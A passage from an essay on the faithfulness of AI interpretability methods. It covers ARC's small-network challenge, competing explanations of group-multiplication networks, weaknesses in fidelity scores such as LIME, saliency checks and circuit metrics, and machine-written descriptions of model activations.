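ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network amounts to checking every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC already had to look for approximate symmetries so that one check could cover several cases. It produced two estimates of the task accuracy, one needing less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

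Checking cases is infeasible for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. It found that neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. If these neurons worked exactly as described, they would take the following values on the list 2, 5, 3, 7.

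| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 6 are more unusual. Each holds the result of subtracting the latest number from the maximum of the list with one recent number left out. Such a maximum is useful because it changes only if the number left out is the largest, in which case it becomes the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99% of the time.

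The hand-built network shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network solves it this way. The two networks must give different answers on at least 3.7% of lists, since one is right 99% of the time and the other 95.3%. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. It had described five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more connections that matter. The five descriptions are approximate, and ARC had not worked out how their errors add up.

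ARC says the explanation is incomplete because it has not yielded an adequate mechanistic estimate of the task accuracy. Someone who rejects ARC's definition of explanation would still have to agree that this one is incomplete, because most of the network remains undescribed. The missing estimate is a result of that gap, and it is useful evidence of the gap because it is hard to explain away. A reader who saw only the account of the five neurons and the 99% result could easily believe that ARC had solved the problem.

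ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's task accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 runs would typically estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the parameters to change the task accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

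### What readers found

Two readers posted analyses of the 432-parameter network in reply to ARC. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula for the signals they receive from the rest of the network. Each signal is approximately a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula's fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.992, but nearer 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

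The reader called the account far from complete, despite a fidelity score of 0.992, which is excellent by most standards. The reader had only a partial idea of how the parameters produce the pattern and no idea how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. The score was high because the formula fits the few neurons it covers, but the score gives no information about the others.

The other reader, Martin Keane, experimented on the network and found that switching off almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy, so it seems to use all of them. When Keane set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, the network was right every time. In this simpler case, Keane found that the neurons' combined state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, so that the output stage can convert the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size depends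 on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

This is a vivid account of how 16 neurons can store a position, and Keane obtained it partly by intervening on the network. Another participant in the discussion applied ARC's standard and asked whether Keane could turn the account into a mechanistic estimate of the task accuracy.

Keane's next attempt came closer. The network is hard to analyse because its neurons switch on and off, but once we know which are on at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and can be reduced to a single operation. Keane derived one such operation for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy. When the largest number came before the second largest, three directions in the network's state accounted for 94 to 98% of the variance in the scores. When it came after, one direction accounted for 87 to 93%. Keane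 was not sure that this was what the question required, and did not report in the reply how often the network is right.

Keane's account also cannot explain the 4.7% of ordinary lists on which the network fails, because it covers the case where the other eight numbers are zero, and the network makes no mistakes in that case. The failures must come from the numbers that Keane removed to make the network easier to read.

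No one seems to have met ARC's challenge since. In ARC's 2026 public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, entrants predict the average activations of networks with random parameters. The contest announcement describes methods for trained networks as "remarkably hard". Even with random parameters, the task proved difficult. In *predicting a network without running* (August 2026), the entrant jamesrahenry reports that cleverly chosen samples still did better than formulas in the first phase, on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. One team calculated that the standard formula method would have come only about fifth even if exact values had replaced all its approximations.

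Entrants also found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 makes it roughly three times more accurate. Two teams found nearly the same constant by trial and error, but nobody has been able to derive it. The constant does not help people understand the network, and it would not count as an explanation by ARC's definition.

### Rival accounts of networks that combine reorderings

ARC knew that its explanation had gaps. Two groups of researchers disagreed about another family of small networks. They published different explanations of the same behaviour, and both looked reasonable.

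The networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs according to certain rules. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains the networks in terms of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix can represent each reordering, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the two reorderings combined. On this account, the network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and picks the reordering that matches the product.

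Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained that these networks work by elimination. A typical neuron's output in an S₅ network depends on whether the combined reordering makes one particular move, such as sending the second object to the fifth place. The neuron stays off if the reordering makes that move, and otherwise can switch on and raise the scores of all the reorderings that don't make it. The right answer's score rises every time a neuron switches on, while each wrong answer misses some of the increases.

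Chughtai and colleagues measured how well their account fitted the networks. For one S₅ network, it explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the input and output parameters and about 90% in the hidden layer, but only 59% in the final scores. For networks that learned clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, the figure for the final scores was 95 to 99%. Although the account described the S₅ network's parameters almost perfectly, the low figure for its final scores suggested that the account was missing something.

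Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, identified what was missing from earlier explanations. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained what the hidden layer does, so they could not say how the network multiplies the matrices. The elimination account did not specify the parameters closely enough to guarantee good performance, and it ignored the output bias parameters, which turned out to be large.

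Wu and colleagues found that the neurons are organised around a small set of vectors (lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows). For the most common matrices in S₅ networks, these are five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each reordering of the five objects reorders the arrows. Every neuron belongs to a pair of arrows, and the network needs all 25 pairs. If it has them, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, whichever two reorderings the network was given, so checking one pair of inputs in effect checks all 14,400.

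A neuron has the structure that Wu and colleagues describe exactly when it has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed, so both earlier groups had identified something real. The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two kinds of four-dimensional matrices much more often than the other. The common kind needs only five arrows and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

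### Testing the accounts by what they can prove

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ to compare the accounts. Like Gross and colleagues, they turned the explanations into proofs of a minimum accuracy on the task. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Build an idealized network that works exactly as the account describes.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealized network scores the right answer above the best wrong one.
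3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones in a way that harms the right answer.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference.

For instance, if the idealized network favours the right answer by 10 points and the real network can deviate by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could deviate by 12, the proof would not guarantee the right answer for that pair, although the network might still give it.

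The elimination account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without output biases, in case the biases were the problem, but got no useful guarantee for those networks either. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

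Wu and colleagues then inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their account. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the relevant neurons varied between them. In others, some pairs of arrows were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the other 55 networks and 50.4% for all 100, so the average for the 45 defective ones was essentially zero.

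Trying to prove something about each network showed that the new account applied to little more than half of them. Yet they all had the same design and near-perfect accuracy on the same task, and both earlier observations about neurons held for all of them, so someone who had examined a few good examples could easily have concluded that the account applied to every network.

Intervention tests had not exposed the gaps in the elimination account. Stander and colleagues had altered an S₅ network in several ways and found results consistent with their explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that had learned clock arithmetic with 53 numbers. The elimination account cannot be true of those networks, because it requires the group to contain nontrivial smaller groups, and this group has none since 53 is prime.

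| Change to the network | Task accuracy, S₅ | Task accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the parameters for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's parameters | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons turn negative values positive instead of setting them to zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are much the same in both columns, so they cannot show that the S₅ networks work by elimination. Lee and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with their doctor-detecting neuron. Interventions can still refute an explanation, and a different set of interventions might have distinguished between these two explanations.

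The proofs have the opposite weakness, since a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an account, even though a high guarantee is strong evidence for one. The elimination account is right about the individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. There is no fixed rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof, so the result depends partly on the skill of the person doing it.

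### Readable ideas before final numbers

In both cases the readable ideas came first. Wu and colleagues started from Chughtai and colleagues' observation that each neuron is tied to one kind of matrix. They guessed the next relationship by analogy with research on clock arithmetic. They then grouped the vectors into clusters, noticed that reorderings permute the clusters, and wrote down the formula for the whole network. They could construct a proof only after that, because a proof has to start from an account of the mechanism. Similarly, ARC needed the pattern of signs in the 10-parameter network before it knew to calculate the ratio of a to b.

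A rule against using conceptual accounts before measuring their accuracy would therefore have stopped this work at the start. It would also have kept Wu and colleagues from using the two earlier explanations, neither of which could guarantee any level of task accuracy.

Wu and colleagues checked each step numerically as they went. For example, they counted a neuron as tied to one kind of matrix only if that kind explained most of the variance in its parameters, with 90% as a suggested threshold. They used these checks to decide whether an idea was worth building on, and later used the proof to test whether the ideas together explained the network. Passing the checks was not enough to show this, since the parameters of the S₅ network in Chughtai and colleagues' table passed easily.

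Elimination is the easiest account of S₅ to explain to a layperson, but it produced the worst guarantee. The account with the best guarantee relies on arrows in four dimensions. Elimination can still help a beginner, because it correctly describes what typical neurons respond to, but it would mislead them if they thought it fully explained why the network is so accurate.

### From small networks to large ones

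Researchers had advantages in these studies that nobody has with a large language model. The tasks are exactly defined, so the right answer is always clear. Running all 14,400 pairs takes about two seconds, so Wu and colleagues could check every guarantee against the actual results. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model, and often nobody can define the correct output. A language model also does many things, so an account of one ability might be accurate while the rest of the model remains unexplained.

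ARC starts with tiny networks because language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo* too. This is a persuasive reason if the goal is a full explanation, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are out of reach. The researchers in the Dallas example, for instance, had no complete account of the model.

A large network can be easier to analyse than a small one. In jamesrahenry's tests on random networks, formulas did better relative to sampling as the layers became wider. With 64 neurons per layer, sampling began to do better than the formulas at a depth of about 24 layers, but with 1,024 neurons per layer the formulas still did better at 48 layers. Averages over many neurons are often more predictable than the behaviour of a few. Training could remove this advantage, so it is unclear whether what makes the 432-parameter network hard to analyse would make a language model even harder.

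The 100 small S₅ networks had the same design and task but differed in mechanism, so an explanation verified for one version of a large model may not hold after the developer retrains it, even if the model's task accuracy stays the same.

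## Tests of whether fidelity scores measure what they claim

ARC followed every step of its ten-parameter network's calculation. Nobody can do that for a large model, so researchers give explanations fidelity scores instead. The accuracy-first view depends on these scores tracking faithfulness. If unfaithful explanations often score well, or faithful ones often score badly, requiring a good score does not protect people from being misled. Researchers have tested the scores mainly on models they set up themselves, so that they knew at least part of the right answer in advance.

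### How LIME trades error against complexity

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used four-step method for explaining a single decision with a local surrogate.

1. Make many variations of the input, for example by removing random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
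4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few words, to the outputs.

The chosen surrogate g makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output on a variation z, and the sum covers all the variations. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues rule out any surrogate that uses more than a fixed number of words by making its Ω infinite.

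The formula combines the concerns of both views. Ribeiro and colleagues hold that an explanation must at least be locally faithful to be meaningful, but also that no user could make sense of a decision from hundreds of weighted inputs. However, Ω only counts words and doesn't measure whether anyone understands them.

The error term depends on σ, which the researcher chooses. In a hypothetical example, an applicant asks for a loan of 30,000, and we vary only the amount.

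| Loan requested | Model's score | Weight if σ = 10,000 | Weight if σ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

With the narrow neighbourhood, the best straight line rises by 0.05 for every extra 10,000, so the applicant would conclude that she should ask for more. With the wide one, the best line falls by 0.10, so she would conclude that she should ask for less. Each line has the smallest possible error for its own weights.

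Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that there may be no faithful straight-line surrogate if a model is very irregular even close to the case. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the variations and showing users the result. This estimate would warn the applicant of a poor fit, but it would still depend on σ.

### Deleting inputs and rebuilding activations

Other scores apply to explanations that highlight parts of an input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for language-processing systems, use two:

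comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(the highlighted words alone)

Here m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a film review is positive. If removing the highlighted words lowers this to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the highlighted words alone give 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

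The two scores can disagree. If the model would make the same prediction from either "superb" or "wonderful" alone, an explanation that highlights only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Its comprehensiveness score is also 0, the same as an irrelevant word would get, because the prediction doesn't change when "superb" is removed and "wonderful" remains.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of choosing words, including LIME and attention (the weights a network uses to combine the words of a text). They also measured how well the chosen words matched those people had marked as evidence.

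| Task | Method | Match with people's choices | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Checking factual claims | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random words | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews, attention agreed better with people, but LIME did better on both fidelity scores. On factual claims, attention did hardly any better than random words. The comparison with random words is essential because a comprehensiveness of 0.129 means little by itself.

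A text with half its words missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in the model's confidence can come from the damage to the text as well as from the loss of evidence. DeYoung and colleagues say it is an open question how best to measure faithfulness.

A reconstructed activation can score highly even when it omits the information that determines the model's decision. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the decision depends only on whether the less variable number is above its mean of zero. A reconstruction that copies the more variable number exactly and sets the other to zero has an FVE of 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99, even though it removes the only number that affects the decision.

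Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that an image classifier's predictions can change even when its activations are rebuilt to minimise reconstruction error. They used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, and rebuilt its activations from a few visual concepts. With an earlier method that minimised only reconstruction error, the classifier labelled just 40% of the pictures of trains correctly. With their own method, which also penalises changes in the predictions, it made no mistakes. Reconstruction scores for written descriptions of activations could have the same weakness.

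### Random networks and disguised bias

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized an image classifier's parameters in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change as this happens. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout, while the maps from two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed.

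Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Some maps still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

Even these tests depended on the choice of score. In maps produced by the integrated gradients method, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized. The original and new maps stayed similar if the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the label, but if it included this, their correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

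A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results also depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method that fails on one set of images may still be informative on another, but researchers have to show that it is.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer could exploit explanation methods. They built models that made decisions about real people or communities based entirely on race or gender, but whose explanations made them look unbiased. They tested two methods, LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide responsibility for a decision among the inputs. The table shows how often the explanation gave the most weight to a harmless input instead of race or gender.

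| Data | Biased by | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In one case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0 after the disguise, although race still determined the decision. A more complicated disguise worked less well against SHAP, in 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities.

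LIME and SHAP both explain a model using its outputs on artificial variations of real cases, but a model can behave differently on the variations than on the real cases. A surrogate could therefore earn a high fidelity score by accurately matching the model on the variations, yet be wrong about what the model does on the real cases.

### Intervention tests and the Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) began their intervention test on the Dallas question with a graph of which internal components had influenced which others. As Šekrst and Geld describe, the component for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". The route through Texas was only a hypothesis until Lindsey and colleagues substituted California for Texas and the model answered "Sacramento".

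Šekrst and Geld conclude that this test reduces the dependence on a surrogate but does not remove it. The researchers who made the graph drew it from a replacement model, which they trained to imitate Claude Haiku 3.5 with components that people could inspect, so "Texas" is a component of the replacement. However, they ran the test on the original model, changing its activations and observing its answer. If the replacement had badly misrepresented the original, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared.

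A successful substitution supports the claim that this activation influences the answer in the predicted way. It doesn't rule out that the model also gets from Dallas to Austin in other ways, and a result from one question about one state is little evidence about questions on other subjects. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so researchers cannot check most of a model's answers this way.

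### One circuit with many scores

To test more than one prompt, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to perform a particular task. They then disable, or "ablate", everything outside it and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

A well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". The score is the percentage of the model's preference for Mary that the circuit keeps:

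preference recovered = (circuit's score for Mary − circuit's score for John) / (model's score for Mary − model's score for John) × 100%

The researchers who found the circuit reported a fidelity score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with slightly different methods.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
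|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from another prompt instead of an average over prompts | Lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
| Ablate at every word instead of only at specified words | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average activation | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and average these, instead of averaging the preferences first | Higher |

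The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specified words, and its median score was well over 100%. This is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The order of averaging can change a fidelity score a great deal. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 1. Averaging the preferences before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Dividing first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average to 525%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average did not show that the circuit and the model behaved differently on many sentences.

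Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks that a compiler had produced from short programs, so the correct mechanism was known. One network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries the position of each character. If researchers replace that connection's activation with zeros, the network loses the position and fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If they instead substitute the activation from another text, the network still works because the position is the same, so the connection seems unnecessary.

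Both results are correct because they answer different questions. The connection belongs in an account of everything the network needs for the task, but not in an account of how it responds to differences between texts. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but all three found the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them against the one that matched the methods' type of ablation.

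### Why matching every output does not settle the mechanism

A surrogate can match a model's every output but work differently inside. For example, "exclusive or" (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The model could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while the surrogate checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output either way |
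|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are all the possible inputs, so testing more outputs can't tell the methods apart, but intervening on a component can. Suppose we think we have found the component that does the first check, and we force its value to 0 when A is 0 and B is 1. If it computes "at least one", the output should fall to 0. If it computes "only A", its value was already 0, so the output should stay at 1.

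Intervening on a trained network can still leave more than one candidate explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough to search every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each in several different places in the network.

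They also tried the reverse order, finding circuits first and then interpreting them. Many different parts of the network computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. Each score measures only one proposed match between neurons and steps, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a different match.

Having several explanations is not always a problem, because a coarse account and a detailed one can both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail and so cannot be unique. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues compared had the same purpose and used the same kind of simplification, and they still disagreed about which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

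Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. If the rule can be as complex as they like, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, so a perfect match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear rules, but this is justified only if networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the rule's complexity against its accuracy without this restriction. LIME's formula also has to balance complexity against accuracy, but the complexity is that of the surrogate.

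How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept any explanation that correctly predicts a network's behaviour or helps people control it. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer, but it does not support a claim that the network uses one algorithm rather than another.

### A study in which the measures disagreed

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied whether an explanation's fidelity improves when the model or the explanation looks better by other measures. They pasted ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. They also added shortcuts that predicted the item, such as a coloured square, a particular background type or a tint over the whole picture. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the item 95% of the time. A robust network should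 still do well on test pictures where the shortcut matches only by chance.

They tried two ways of making networks rely on the clothing. One changed the training pictures, most successfully by including versions that showed only the item. The other penalised a network if its heat map highlighted anything outside the item. They measured fidelity by removing pixels in order, from most to least highlighted and then in reverse:

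fidelity = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Lᵢ is 1 if the decision is unchanged after i steps of removing the least highlighted pixels, and 0 if it changes. Mᵢ is the same for the most highlighted pixels. The cubed term gives more weight to early steps. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth only 0.17.

Changing the pictures raised average accuracy on the chance-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points but only modestly increased the share of the heat map that fell on the item. Penalising the heat maps increased that share by up to 14 points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The penalty made the maps more plausible without a comparable change in how the networks made decisions.

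Fidelity scores followed neither accuracy nor reliance on the clothing. When backgrounds matched the clothing item 95% of the time, one type of network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing after training on pictures of the item alone, but its fidelity score fell for all six explanation methods tested, including LIME and SHAP.

The score could still be right despite the fall. Before the extra training, a map that highlighted the shortcut could be highly faithful, because the network was using the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern with coloured squares when they combined all their training techniques. They suggest that the maps moved towards the clothing further than the network's decisions did, so the lower score correctly reflected a growing mismatch. But they also ask whether scores based on removing pixels capture the right idea of faithfulness.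 The experiment cannot settle this, since nobody knows exactly what a correct map of these networks would look like.

### What a required score has to specify

A requirement that every explanation have a fidelity score is incomplete unless it also specifies the question, the cases and the changes used in the test. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that a simple rule agreed with its model on 97 of 100 real applications similar to hers. This would help her judge whether the rule is likely to predict the model's next decision, but it would not support the claim that her debts caused the refusal. To test that claim, the bank would have to change the debts on her application and run the model again.

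People who hold the accuracy-first view can therefore require a score for a particular claim, but not a single number for how faithful an explanation is. Sun similarly concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. A general pass mark also can't work if reasonable changes of method move the same circuit's score from 87% to over 100%. Even a high score doesn't show that an explanation will help anyone, and researchers can find that out only by testing the explanation with readers.

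Readers could not have noticed most of these failures for themselves. The heat maps of random networks looked sensible, and the explanations of the biased models were short, clear and wrong. Researchers found the failures by measuring models they had deliberately randomized, biased or compiled. This is a reason to keep measuring fidelity, although someone who takes the accessibility view might conclude that such unreliable scores are not worth having.

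A better-chosen measurement can also be very simple. Slack and colleagues hid from LIME that their COMPAS model rated every African-American defendant in the test data as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. A table of the model's real decisions by race would have revealed this immediately.

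## Experiments with machine-written descriptions of a model's internal states

Most of the explanations in those tests were heat maps, weighted inputs or circuits, which researchers can easily turn into predictions. An English sentence is harder to score, but since 2023 researchers have automated the process by having one language model write a description and another use it to make predictions. This produces a plain-language explanation with a numerical score, which is what proponents of the accuracy-first view want.

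### Sentences about single neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's best language model, to describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. Their method has three steps.

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text marked with the neuron's activity at each word, and writes a sentence about what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that has only this sentence predicts the neuron's activity at each word of some other passages.
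3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two are unrelated.

"Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models" reports scores for machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

Even those scores need careful interpretation because, as Šekrst and Geld and the OpenAI researchers note, the test can't distinguish a description of what a neuron does from a description of something correlated with it. Suppose a neuron switches on only for surnames that follow a title such as "Dr", but its description is just "surnames". If 100 words from a formal newspaper include ten surnames, nine of them with titles, the description has a correlation of 0.94 with the neuron's activity. If 100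 words from a sports report include ten surnames but only two have titles, the correlation falls to 0.43.

Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 descriptions in two stricter ways. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its description, and only on those. They also changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model's output changed as the description implied. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected effect on the output.

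### Turning an activation into text and back

A single neuron is a tiny part of a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a whole activation at once in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which here is a passage of English.

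The method uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor.

1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
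3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, processes these passages and produces a list of numbers.
4. The researchers calculate the squared distance between this list and the original activation.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small one.

If training starts with unmodified copies, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both copies preliminary training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

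After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, so 20% to 40% of the variance is still lost when the activation is converted into English.

Text can give a low rebuilding error without being true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start's style now helps prevent this. The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to test whether the two copies were using a private code. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

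### Higher scores with as many false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. Because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains, they used five kinds of case in which they could predict some of the contents, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the system for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

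The FVE was less useful for comparing different models. The Opus 4.6 system had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. Other differences between the models may explain this, so the result doesn't show that a low FVE is harmless. It is evidence against requiring the same minimum FVE for every model.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. One false claim came when Opus 4.6 was working on a couplet about a carrot. The description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Most false claims were closer to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% about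 finer details.

The writing in the descriptions also became steadily worse. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove contradictions, or condensed them to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially. This is expected because both changes discard information, but it means that the description of an activation with the highest FVE would not be the most readable one.

To test whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were too noisy to establish whether a particular claim was true. True claims were also more likely to appear in the descriptions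 of several neighbouring words, so repetition helped to identify them.

These results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They do not show how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model is doing with the text, which is usually what people want to know.

### A warm start made of false guesses

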